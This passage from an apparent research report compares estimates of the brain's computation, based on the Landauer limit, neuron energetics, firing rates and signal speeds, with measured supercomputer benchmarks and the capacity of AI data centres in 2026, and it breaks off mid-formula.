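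Ordinary electronics may be unable to reach the minimum heat for erasing a bit, however slowly they run. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) tested a silicon cell of the kind used for main memory in most computers, which stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. They counted the electrons one by one and found that erasure always released more heat than the minimum, even when done very slowly. Across many stored bits, the charge clusters around two separate values, one for 0 and one for 1. If the cell's voltages were held at any fixed setting, the charge would settle around a single value. The cell therefore starts out of thermal equilibrium and loses energy as soon as erasure begins. The researchers expect the same problem in many circuits built from transistors and capacitors.

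### How many bits a brain could erase

The calculation for the brain takes two steps:

- At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit.
- Dividing 20 joules per second by this gives 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second, which Carlsmith rounds to 7 × 10^21.

The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out to Carlsmith that cold air around the head makes no difference to the upper bound, because the brain has to release its heat into the skull and blood. The figure of 20 watts is generous, since most estimates lie between 10 and 20, and perhaps 25% to 40% of the energy goes to maintenance such as making proteins. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts only the 3.7 watts it attributes to electrical spiking in the cortex, which gives 1.2 × 10^21 bits per second.

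Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, also started from 20 watts at body temperature but arrived at 1.6 × 10^22 bit erasures per second. He gave the Landauer limit as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half the correct value. He probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693), since kT times 0.301 is 1.29 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing 20 watts by that gives 1.55 × 10^22 per second, which rounds to his answer. The error makes his bound 2.3 times too high, which matters little at this level of precision.

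A more basic worry is that such a simple division may not be valid. In Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist who studies the thermodynamics of computation, called the correct calculation "a subtle and interesting question" that would take a large research project to answer. The brain constantly takes in new information and performs many computations at once, so its total entropy hardly changes, whereas Landauer's principle concerns the fall in entropy at each step.

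### From erased bits to FLOP

A FLOP usually turns two numbers into one. If a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, it can't recover the two numbers it added. If each number has n bits, the operation erases at least n bits. Dividing 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second by 8 bits per FLOP gives a ceiling of about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s for 8-bit arithmetic, which rounds to Carlsmith's 10^21. For 64-bit arithmetic, the ceiling is about 10^20 FLOP/s.

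Real circuits erase many more bits while computing an answer. According to an analysis that Carlsmith cites, the most efficient of several digital designs for multiplying two n-bit numbers erases 8n² bits. Existing chips erase roughly one bit each time a transistor switches, and an 8-bit multiplier has about 3,000 transistors.

| What an 8-bit operation erases | Bits | Ceiling at 20 watts (FLOP/s) |
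|---|---|---|
| Only the information missing from the answer | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| Everything lost inside an economical digital multiplier | 512 | 10^19 |
| One bit for each transistor in an ordinary multiplier | 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 |

Carlsmith gave little weight to the smaller upper bounds because they depend on how engineers build multipliers. A safe upper bound has to assume that each operation uses as little energy as possible.

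All three ceilings apply to a digital computer with the brain's power supply. They are upper bounds on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain only if the brain's smallest useful operation erases at least one bit on average and one FLOP is enough to reproduce whatever matters about that operation. If both conditions hold, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is sufficient. Lowering the bound to 10^21 also requires the brain's operations to erase about 8 bits each, as 8-bit FLOP do.

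### Reversible steps

The first claim would be false if the brain computed without erasing much information. In principle, any computation can be done in reversible steps, which allow the input to be recovered. A computer that keeps the 23 along with the 81 can recover the 58, so it has lost no information. Computing this way takes fairly modest extra memory and time. The philosopher of physics David Wallace gave Carlsmith an example showing that a computation's difficulty has little to do with how much information it erases. Splitting a large number into its two prime factors can take an enormous number of FLOP, but it loses no information, since multiplying the factors gives the number back.

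Two physicists nonetheless expected the brain to erase a great deal of information. Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of discarding information. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to extract from them something as simple as which way to dodge a rock. Jared Kaplan expected about one erasure per operation in any computing system, because a system can do few complicated things with a single bit before discarding it. Neurons also reset their voltage after every spike, which erases whatever information the voltage held. Christiano was less convinced that erasure is the default. He thought that if cells had some way to compute reversibly, brains might have relied on it from the start.

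The stronger reply is that neurons seem unsuited to saving energy by avoiding erasure. This works only in a machine that wastes almost no energy in other ways, and engineers find such machines extremely hard to build. Neurons are large and warm, amplify signals to overcome noise, and depend on the diffusion of chemicals, which itself increases entropy. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, saw no sign of anything like it in biology. But he also thought that some processes in the brain could be close to reversible and play a part in computation, and that too little is known to rule this out.

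Christiano also argued for a limit without relying on Landauer's principle. Cells get most of their energy from ATP molecules, each of which releases about 25 kT. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would limit it to less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The ten-molecule minimum is his expert judgment, and nobody has measured it.

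### Analogue computation

The second claim, that one FLOP is enough to imitate one of the brain's operations, is harder to defend. An analogue device computes with continuous quantities such as currents, and it can do in one physical step what takes a digital computer many. For example, two currents add up wherever two wires meet. Sarpeshkar calculated in 1998 that an analogue circuit can multiply two 8-bit quantities with 4 to 8 transistors, while a digital circuit needs about 3,000. If synapses and dendrites work in this way, a digital computer could need hundreds of FLOP to imitate a process that erases one bit.

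The Landauer limit concerns discrete bits, so it is also less clear how it applies to an analogue device. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), a guide to machine learning for device physicists, mentions this objection and gives a version of the limit for analogue computing. That version addresses how much energy the device must use, but not how many FLOP a digital computer would need to replace it.

In his essay, Sandberg divided the brain's maximum rate of bit erasures among 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each. With the correct Landauer limit, each synapse gets about 8.4 million erasures per second. He then considered simulating every synapse with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which takes 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse. If each FLOP erases 8 bits, that makes 9.6 million erasures per second, slightly more than the limit allows. Even a digital computer operating at the Landauer limit could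 not run this model in real time on 20 watts. Real synapses don't need to do these calculations because their ion channels produce the behavior physically.

So the brain's energy supply doesn't limit the computation needed to simulate a brain in detail. It can limit the computation needed to do the brain's tasks, but only if simpler models are good enough, and the evidence on neuron models gives some reason to think they are. Scaled up to the whole brain, the first network that imitated a cortical neuron would need about twice as much computation as Carlsmith's 8-bit ceiling allows, but the later, smaller network would need several hundred times less than the ceiling.

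The experts Carlsmith consulted disagreed about how secure the inference is. Several thought the FLOP/s needed to match the brain were probably orders of magnitude below the number of bits it could erase per second, and Wolpert expected the method to give a large overestimate. Others, like Frank, were more cautious. Carlsmith thought it very unlikely that the brain's tasks need more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but admitted that the most persuasive arguments concern how much energy neurons waste. Those arguments depend little on Landauer's principle, and without it there is no particular reason to allow exactly one FLOP for every kT ln 2 of energy.

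### How far above the limit neurons work

Measurements leave little doubt that neurons use far more energy than physics requires. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated how much energy cells in the blowfly's retina use to convey a known amount of information. Carlsmith quotes their conclusion that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum, which they took to be kT per bit.

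Later work gives figures of a similar size or larger:

- The review *Information thermodynamics* (2024) puts the energy needed to send one bit through a chemical synapse at about 10^5 kT, and the energy a synapse needs to acquire one bit during learning at about 5 × 10^6 kT.
- The physicist Karlheinz Meier, whose estimate Sandberg reports, allowed 10^-14 joules for each transmission at a synapse, over 3 million times the Landauer limit.
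- *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* gives 2.3 × 10^-11 joules for one spike, enough to erase 7.8 billion bits. Christiano's rough estimate is that a spike conveys about 10 bits.

Sandberg compared the brain's total power with the minimum power needed to erase the information its neurons lose. In one simple model, a network loses about one bit for each spike. At one spike per second, 10^11 neurons would lose 10^11 bits per second. Erasing them at the Landauer limit would take 3 × 10^-10 watts, and the brain uses nearly 10^11 times as much.

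Some of this energy is used to send signals over a distance, so not all of it reflects inefficient computing. Cells can be much more efficient at other tasks. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, the machinery that builds proteins from genetic instructions uses only about ten times the Landauer limit. Neurons could contain an equally efficient kind of computation that no one has noticed, though there is no evidence that they do.

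Ma and Guo reached the opposite conclusion, that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. They calculated this ratio rather than measuring it. They assumed that the brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second and that each erases 128 bits, which would take at least 2.37 watts. They then compared this with the roughly 3 watts they allotted to computing and communication. The number of operations comes from their calculation with the Planck time, so the ratio deserves no more weight than that calculation.

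Dividing the brain's power by the energy neurons actually use, instead of the theoretical minimum, gives much lower figures. With Laughlin's range, 20 watts supports about 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^16 bits per second. In 1989, Merkle divided 10 watts by the 5 × 10^-15 joules that a spike uses to jump from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next, which gives 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. He took this as roughly the number of operations at synapses, and estimated a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. Both ranges fall within Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, but this is weak support, because neither a bit sent by a fly's cell nor a jump along an axon is a FLOP.

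The Landauer calculation gives only an upper limit. It depends only on power and temperature, so a 20-watt heating pad at body temperature has the same limit as a brain, 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. The limit does weaken the case for the highest published figures. If it holds, the brain's tasks need less than the 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom listed for simulating ion channels and cell chemistry, although a faithful emulation might still need that much.

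## Benchmark measurements of supercomputers and AI data centres

Estimates of the computation needed to match or emulate a brain run from about 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, to 10^25 FLOP/s for an emulation that tracks the chemistry inside cells. Computer speeds are more certain because engineers can time a machine on a test problem, but they depend heavily on the test. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the public rankings, reaches 2.2 exaflop/s on one standard benchmark and a hundredth of that on another. Its speed when simulating a brain is close to the lower figure.

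### What the TOP500 measures

Since 1993 the TOP500 project has ranked the world's supercomputers twice a year by their scores on the High Performance Linpack (HPL) benchmark. The computer solves n equations in n unknowns, where nearly every unknown appears in every equation. It subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to remove an unknown, repeats this until only one unknown is left, and then works backwards to find the rest. This takes about ⅔n³ FLOP, and the score is that number divided by the time taken.

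The computer scientist Jack Dongarra, who helped create both the test and the list, gives n as 37,647,359 for LineShine's run (*Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, 2026). At 8 bytes per number, the equations fill about 11 petabytes of memory, and solving them takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or four and a half hours at LineShine's speed. Each number is used in about 25 million operations on average, so the processors seldom have to wait for new data. LineShine ran at 80% of its theoretical peak.

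HPL requires 64-bit accuracy, about 16 decimal digits, which is far more than brains seem to need. AI companies commonly train their models with 8-bit numbers. LineShine's theoretical peak is 2.7 exaflop/s for 64-bit numbers, 11 for 16-bit numbers and about 40 for 8-bit integers. A related benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets a machine do most of the calculation at low precision and then correct the answer. TOP500 (2026) ranks El Capitan, an American machine, first on this benchmark at 16.7 exaflop/s, over nine times its HPL score.

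An HPL score therefore understates how much brain-like arithmetic a machine could do. But it overstates the machine's performance in another respect, because the brain's connections are sparse, and programs that work on sparse data spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory or from other processors. A table with a row and a column for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would have an entry in only one of every 7 million to 70 million cells.

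### The fastest ranked machines

Five machines exceeded or equalled 1 exaflop/s on the November 2026 list:

- LineShine, in Shenzhen, China: 2.198 exaflop/s
- El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California: 1.809
- Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee: 1.353
- Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois: 1.012
- JUPITER Booster, at the Jülich research centre in Germany: 1.000

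LineShine entered the list in June 2026 as the first Chinese leader since 2017. Dividing its HPL score by various figures for the brain gives:

| FLOP/s for one brain | Where the figure comes from | LineShine's speed in brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 220,000 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 2,200 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's range, and Bostrom's high figure in 1998 | 22 |
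| 10^18 | Emulation with individual spiking neurons | 2.2 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith's ceiling from the brain's energy supply | 1/450 |
| 10^25 | Emulation that includes cell chemistry | 1/4,500,000 |

LineShine's arithmetic speed exceeds every estimate based on counting synapses and spikes, including the 1.72 exaflop/s that Ma and Guo obtained with an impossibly high firing rate. Using LineShine's 8-bit peak instead would multiply the values in the last column by 18, but LineShine would still reach only a twenty-fifth of the energy ceiling, which Carlsmith also calculated for 8-bit arithmetic.

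### Checking Bostrom's dates

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, according to Bostrom, who assumed that this record would double every 12 to 18 months. The low figure for the brain, 10^14, was about six doublings away, and the high figure, 10^17, was sixteen. Both forecasts came true:

| Speed | Bostrom's forecast | First TOP500 leader above it | HPL score |
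|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | Blue Gene/L, June 2005 | 1.37 × 10^14 |
| 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | Summit, June 2018 | 1.22 × 10^17 |

The record doubled about every 15 months between the end of 1997 and June 2018, which is in the middle of Bostrom's range. The second forecast was more accurate than he had reason to expect, since he thought the trend had little predictive power beyond about 2012. In August 2000 he added a more specific forecast that IBM's Blue Gene would exceed 10^15 operations per second around 2005, but no machine passed that speed on HPL until Roadrunner in June 2008.

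Growth has since slowed, with the record doubling about every 23 months from Summit to LineShine. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026) reports that the top ten did not change between June and November 2026, and that only 27 new machines joined the list, the fewest in its history.

When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the fastest supercomputer on the HPL benchmark was China's Tianhe-2, at 33.9 petaflop/s. That was 340 times Bostrom's low estimate for the brain and a third of his high one, so he was right that the best supercomputers were within the range of plausible estimates. His claim that the brain still compared favourably with computers is harder to defend on arithmetic speed. Tianhe-2's score was 34 times Carlsmith's central estimate. The brain would have been ahead only if it performed the equivalent of more than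 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is possible but near or above the top of Carlsmith's range.

### AI data centres

Bostrom expected AI researchers to wait up to ten years for computers as fast as the best experimental machines. By 2026 AI companies had far more computing power than the national laboratories, and most of it does not appear on the TOP500 list. Andrew Rohl, director of Australia's National Computational Infrastructure, said that many of the most powerful AI systems are not on the list for reasons of secrecy or cost (Liu, 2026, *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking*, CNN). He added that the list is a poor measure of AI capability because its HPL benchmark dates from an era of traditional scientific computing.

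Owners of AI data centres rarely publish complete details of their hardware, so Epoch AI estimates the hardware from satellite images, building permits and company statements. For example, the number and size of the fans on the cooling equipment indicate how much heat the computers give off and therefore how much power they use. Researchers then work out how many chips that power could run and express the result in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines one H100-equivalent as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers.

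These were the largest sites in Epoch AI's data at the end of November 2026:

| Site | H100-equivalents | 8-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, Tennessee) | 1,475,000 | 2.9 × 10^21 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI and Oracle, Texas) | 1,019,000 | 2.0 × 10^21 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon, Indiana) | 818,000 | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Prometheus (Meta, Ohio) | 770,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft, Georgia) | 769,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 |

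All five exceed 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought should be more than enough to match a brain. Colossus 2 has about 70 times LineShine's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The site has enough computing power for 2.9 million brains if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 29,000 if each needs 10^17.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In February 2026, the largest had 490,000 H100-equivalents, or just under 10^21 FLOP/s. New Carlisle passed 10^21 FLOP/s in March with 690,000. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028, or 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That number of operations per second would slightly exceed the 7 × 10^21 bits per second that a brain's power supply would let it erase.

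Colossus 2 has about 1/3,400 of the 10^25 FLOP/s needed to emulate cell chemistry, and all the world's AI chips together would still fall well short. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) puts the total for the sites that Epoch AI tracks at 15.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be from 30% to 79%. That makes about 34 million H100-equivalents worldwide, or 7 × 10^22 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of 10^25.

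These figures are rougher than HPL scores. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that about 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The speeds are also theoretical peaks, which real programs do not reach. Neither problem matters much for a comparison in orders of magnitude. A bigger problem is that a site may not work as a single computer. Its owner can divide it among many users and jobs, and the links between buildings may be too slow for one program to use all the buildings efficiently. A site that could run a million separate programs at 10^15 FLOP/s each might therefore be unable to run a single program at 10^21 FLOP/s.

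### The price of a petaflop/s

A single H100 does more arithmetic per second than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Buyers paid roughly $25,000 to $40,000 for one in 2023, when the chips were scarce. Epoch AI's cost model gives a lower figure for large sites in 2026, based on $26 billion for servers and network equipment per gigawatt of computing power. At that rate, the equipment for Colossus 2, which draws up to 1.246 gigawatts, would have cost about $32 billion, or $22,000 per H100-equivalent. This works out to about $11,000 per petaflop/s of 8-bit arithmetic, or $16,000 with the land and buildings.

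Drexler gave $150,000 as the price of a petaflop/s in 2017. The machines of that time reached this speed with 16-bit numbers. At the same precision, a petaflop/s costs about $22,000 in 2026, roughly a seventh of the 2017 price.

The older forecasts used the price of one brain's worth of computing power. At $11,000 per petaflop/s, $1,000 buys 9 × 10^13 operations per second, which is close to Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for the brain. He expected a $1,000 machine to reach that level around 2030. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of a brain by about 2023, but his 1999 estimate for the brain was 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which would still cost about $220,000 in 2026. Both forecasters made similar assumptions about progress in hardware, and most of the difference between these results comes from their estimates of the brain.

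### Storing the synapses

The chip that matches Carlsmith's central figure has far too little memory to hold a brain's synaptic weights. The best-known estimate of the information in a synapse comes from Bartol and colleagues, who in 2015 used electron microscopy to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus. Sometimes one axon formed two synapses on the same stretch of dendrite. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes was probably random. The researchers used these differences, which were small, and the full range of synapse sizes in the tissue to calculate that synapses could have about 26 distinguishable strengths. Storing one of 26 values takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

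At 4.7 bits each, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would store 59 to 590 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take about 700 to 7,000 of them to hold this data, at a cost of $16 million to $160 million if each is $22,000. A single H100, however, has enough arithmetic speed for Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation.

A program that imitates the brain's wiring must also record where each synapse leads. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, nearly eight times as many as storing the synapse's weight. Weights and destinations together need about 0.5 to 5 petabytes. Because many connections are local, programmers could record the destinations in fewer bits, but the wiring would still account for most of the information.

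| System | Memory in petabytes |
|---|---|
| One H100 | 0.00008 |
| Synaptic weights only | 0.06 to 0.6 |
| Weights and destinations | 0.5 to 5 |
| Sunway TaihuLight, TOP500 leader in 2016 and 2017 | 1.3 |
| El Capitan | 5.9 |
| LineShine | 13 |

The largest supercomputers therefore have enough memory for a static description of the synapses, though only about 1.5 of LineShine's 13 petabytes are fast memory next to the processors. The estimate is for one number per synapse and would be higher if each synapse had several interacting variables, as Benna and Fusi proposed.

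Bostrom argued in 1998 that memory would probably not be the bottleneck. Computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. A synapse that stored about one byte and received 100 signals per second would need only a hundredth of a byte for each signal per second, so a computer fast enough to do the brain's work would have more than enough memory.

Both parts of this argument have failed. LineShine has one byte of memory for every 170 FLOP/s of its HPL score, and an H100 has one byte for every 25,000 FLOP/s of its 8-bit speed. The average synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so a program that does one operation per spike needs 0.6 to 6 bytes for each operation per second. Even at 100 FLOP per spike, the top of Carlsmith's range, an H100 has at most a hundredth of the memory the program would need to use the chip's full speed.

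These requirements apply only to software that stores something for every synapse. The language model DeepSeek-V3 needs about a hundredth of the storage in the lowest estimate for the synaptic weights, so useful software may need much less storage than the brain's synapses appear to provide.

### Moving the data

The TOP500 project also publishes results for HPCG, the High Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark. Like HPL, it requires solving a large set of equations, but each equation contains at most 27 of the unknowns. The computer starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly. Each improvement requires reading all the numbers but doing only a few operations with each, so memory speed limits performance.

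| System | HPL, petaflop/s | HPCG, petaflop/s | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |

Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's speed on HPL but nearly three-quarters of its speed on HPCG. LineShine's HPCG speed of 22 petaflop/s is 22 times Carlsmith's central figure, but only about a fifth of 10^17. This comparison somewhat understates LineShine's capacity because HPCG uses 64-bit numbers. The same memory could deliver up to eight times as many 8-bit numbers per second.

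HPCG also makes Bostrom's statement about 2014 more plausible. Tianhe-2 scored about 0.6 petaflop/s on it, less than Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. Someone who thinks the brain's work resembles HPCG more than HPL could reasonably say that the brain was still ahead that year.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, directly tested how fast a supercomputer runs when it simulates a brain. They simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes (the separate computers that make it up). The program sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1% of those nodes' theoretical peak and close to LineShine's HPCG score.

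Most of the difficulty was in delivering the spikes. The program divides the neurons among nearly 300,000 processes, and each process has to send news of its spikes to about 19,000 others on average. A typical message is only 357 bytes long, whereas the network works well with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent separately, such messages would use less than a twentieth of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues dealt with this in several ways:

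- The program bundles messages that are going in the same direction and passes them on from one process to the next.
- Spikes take time to travel along an axon, so the program uses this delay to send messages early, while the processors are busy with other work.
- Each thread (a stream of instructions running alongside others) updates its own set of neurons, so two threads never try to change the same number at once.
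- To save memory, the program can regenerate a synapse by a fixed rule when it needs it. Izhikevich had done something similar in 2005.

As in earlier simulations, the builders had to generate the wiring, here from brain scans that show only bundles of fibres. The simulation's speed shows that even a carefully written program can leave 99% of a supercomputer's arithmetic capacity unused if it has a brain's pattern of communication. The speed is not an estimate of the computation a brain needs.

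AI data centres have the same problem in a milder form. A model that writes text for many users must keep each user's earlier text in memory and read it again for every new token. Epoch AI therefore devised an index of how many users' requests a chip can serve at once. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, by this index, the capacity of all the AI chips ever sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. The newer chips had more and faster memory, better links to one another, and support for shorter numbers. The index is itself theoretical, and when Epoch AI checked it with a real model, Kimi K3, one of Nvidia's newest chips handled about half as much work as predicted.

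### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. It uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit of the Graph500 benchmark. In this benchmark, the computer builds a huge random graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges. It then picks 64 starting points and searches outwards from each, first to all the neighbours, then to their neighbours, until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of edges it follows per second. The search involves almost no arithmetic, and because the graph is random, the next point is often stored in a distant part of the machine.

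A brain cannot run this test, but it is also a network, with neurons as points and synapses as edges. AI Impacts counted one traversal each time a spike reaches a synapse:

- 1.8 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS
- 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 2 spikes per second = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

AI Impacts offered this as a fairly independent check on estimates of the brain's arithmetic. Its brain estimate is less independent, because it uses the same count of spikes through synapses that Carlsmith and others multiply by some number of FLOP. However, it doesn't require guessing that number. Only the synapse count and the firing rate remain uncertain, and the range covers a factor of 36 instead of Carlsmith's 10,000.

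The comparison assumes that communication between neurons matters most, so that signals within a single neuron can be ignored. It also assumes that following an edge conveys about as much information as a spike. A spike's exact timing could carry more, but doubling the number of moments at which a neuron could fire adds only one bit, and one of the researchers expected the difference to be less than about a factor of two. The calculation also treats the average firing rate of neurons as the average rate at synapses, which would be wrong if the busiest neurons had unusually many or few synapses.

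The largest benchmark graphs have about 2 trillion points with an average of 32 connections each, while the brain has about 100 billion neurons with several thousand connections each. AI Impacts thought this difference would matter little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of connections. Many of the brain's connections are local, which should make its network easier for a computer to handle than a random one.

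In November 2014 the supercomputer Sequoia held the record at 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the low estimate for the brain. On the November 2025 list the leader was a group of 8,192 H100s in Dallas, which reached 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, according to Nvidia. That is 23 times the low estimate for the brain and about two-thirds of the high one. The test graph had 35 trillion edges, which made it no more than a fifth the size of the network of synapses that AI Impacts assumed.

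Those 8,192 chips have a peak speed of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, 160 times the top of Carlsmith's range, but their TEPS score was below the top of the brain's range. In the time they took to follow one edge, they could have done about 40,000 arithmetic operations. If human-level software has to send as many separate messages as the brain does, the machines of 2025 were roughly level with one brain, and their lead in arithmetic would help little. Software that needs fewer or larger messages, as most current AI models do, can use much more of that lead.

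Communication on this scale is also expensive. In 2015 AI Impacts estimated that renting enough TEPS to match a brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and expected the price to fall below $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years. The Dallas machine costs about $7,000 an hour before electricity, assuming $22,000 per chip spread over three years. At that price, matching the brain would cost $300 to $11,000 an hour. The cost was therefore still above $100 an hour in 2025, but the forecast period runs until 2029.

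## Measured speed and size limits of neurons and electronics

Benchmarks measure machines that already exist. To argue that the ultimate limits of hardware lie far beyond those of living tissue, Bostrom compared components instead. The passage that AI Impacts reprints makes five comparisons:

| | Brain | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one element | about 200 spikes per second (200 Hz) | about 2 billion clock cycles per second (2 GHz) |
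| Speed of signals | 120 m/s or less | 300,000,000 m/s |
| Number of elements | just under 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | enough to fill a warehouse or more |
| Storage | four or five items in working memory, about a billion bits in long-term memory | potentially far more of both |
| Reliability | noisy cells that tire within hours and decay within decades | reliable parts that do neither |

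By these figures, electronic elements are ten million times faster than neurons, and electronic signals travel 2.5 million times faster than nerve signals. Measurements show that some of the figures are too favourable to the brain. But the ratio between component speeds doesn't show how much faster a machine would think, and current AI's speed advantage is far smaller than ten million times.

### How fast neurons fire

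Some human neurons can fire faster than 200 spikes per second, though many others cannot reach that rate. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, tested fast-spiking cells in slices of tissue that surgeons had removed from patients, most of whom had epilepsy. They injected increasingly strong half-second currents until the spikes became too small to count. The maximum rates of the 92 human cells averaged 338 spikes per second and ranged from 191 to 641. Monkey cells averaged 450.

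Fast-spiking cells inhibit their neighbours. Pyramidal cells, which carry most of the cortex's long-distance signals, are slower. In *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons*, Yoon, Silva and colleagues (2026) stimulated slices of human cortex with 20, 50 or 100 pulses per second for 0.4 seconds. The fast-spiking cells kept up at all three rates, but the pyramidal cells kept up only at 20 pulses per second. Inhibition from other cells explained part of the difference, but the pyramidal cells still fell behind when the researchers blocked this inhibition with a drug.

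A 2 GHz processor's clock therefore runs about 3 million times as fast as the fastest of these human cells can fire, and 100 million times as fast as a pyramidal cell firing at 20 spikes per second. Bostrom's figure of ten million lies between the two. These firing rates all occur under strong stimulation, whereas the brain's energy supply keeps the average near 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that high rates occur mainly in short bursts, in a subset of neurons.

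### Signal speed and the size of a brain

Bostrom used signal speed to calculate how large a brain could be while still working as a single unit. If a signal must travel between any two points and back within 10 milliseconds, it has 5 milliseconds each way, so at 120 m/s the brain can be at most 0.6 metres across. A sphere of that width has a volume of 4/3 × π × 0.3³ = 0.113 cubic metres, about 80 times that of a human brain.

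Bostrom put the size limit for an electronic system at 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. The passage mentions the speed of light, which would allow 1.8 × 10^18 cubic metres, but according to the book's note, Bostrom assumed signals travel at 70% of that speed, roughly as in optical fibre.

Signals in the human brain travel much slower than 120 m/s. *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements from 74 people aged 4 to 51 who had electrodes on the surface of their brains during assessment for epilepsy surgery. The researchers sent a pulse through one pair of electrodes, timed the first response at others, and divided the length of the connecting nerve tract by the delay. In adults, signals travelled at about 3 to 6 m/s along the long tracts and 2 to 3 m/s between neighbouring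 folds. The delay includes the receiving cells' response, so signals travel somewhat faster along the axons themselves.

Some connections are slower still. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* (2025) gives about 0.2 m/s for the thinnest cortical axons, those without myelin, a fatty sheath that speeds up conduction. Each speed allows a different size of brain:

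| Signal | Speed | Greatest width for a 10-millisecond round trip | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin axon without myelin | 0.2 m/s | 1 millimetre | 0.5 cubic millimetres |
| Long tract in an adult brain | 6 m/s | 3 centimetres | 14 cubic centimetres |
| Bostrom's figure for axons | 120 m/s | 60 centimetres | 0.113 cubic metres |
| Optical fibre | 2.1 × 10^8 m/s | 1,050 kilometres | 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres |
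| Light in a vacuum | 3 × 10^8 m/s | 1,500 kilometres | 1.8 × 10^18 cubic metres |

An ordinary human brain is already too large to meet Bostrom's requirement. The typical one-way delay in the adults was 20 to 30 milliseconds, so a round trip takes about 50 milliseconds.

The reason is the thickness of the axons. Skoven, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities*, use a standard formula for axons with myelin:

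speed in m/s = (5.5 ÷ g) × diameter in micrometres

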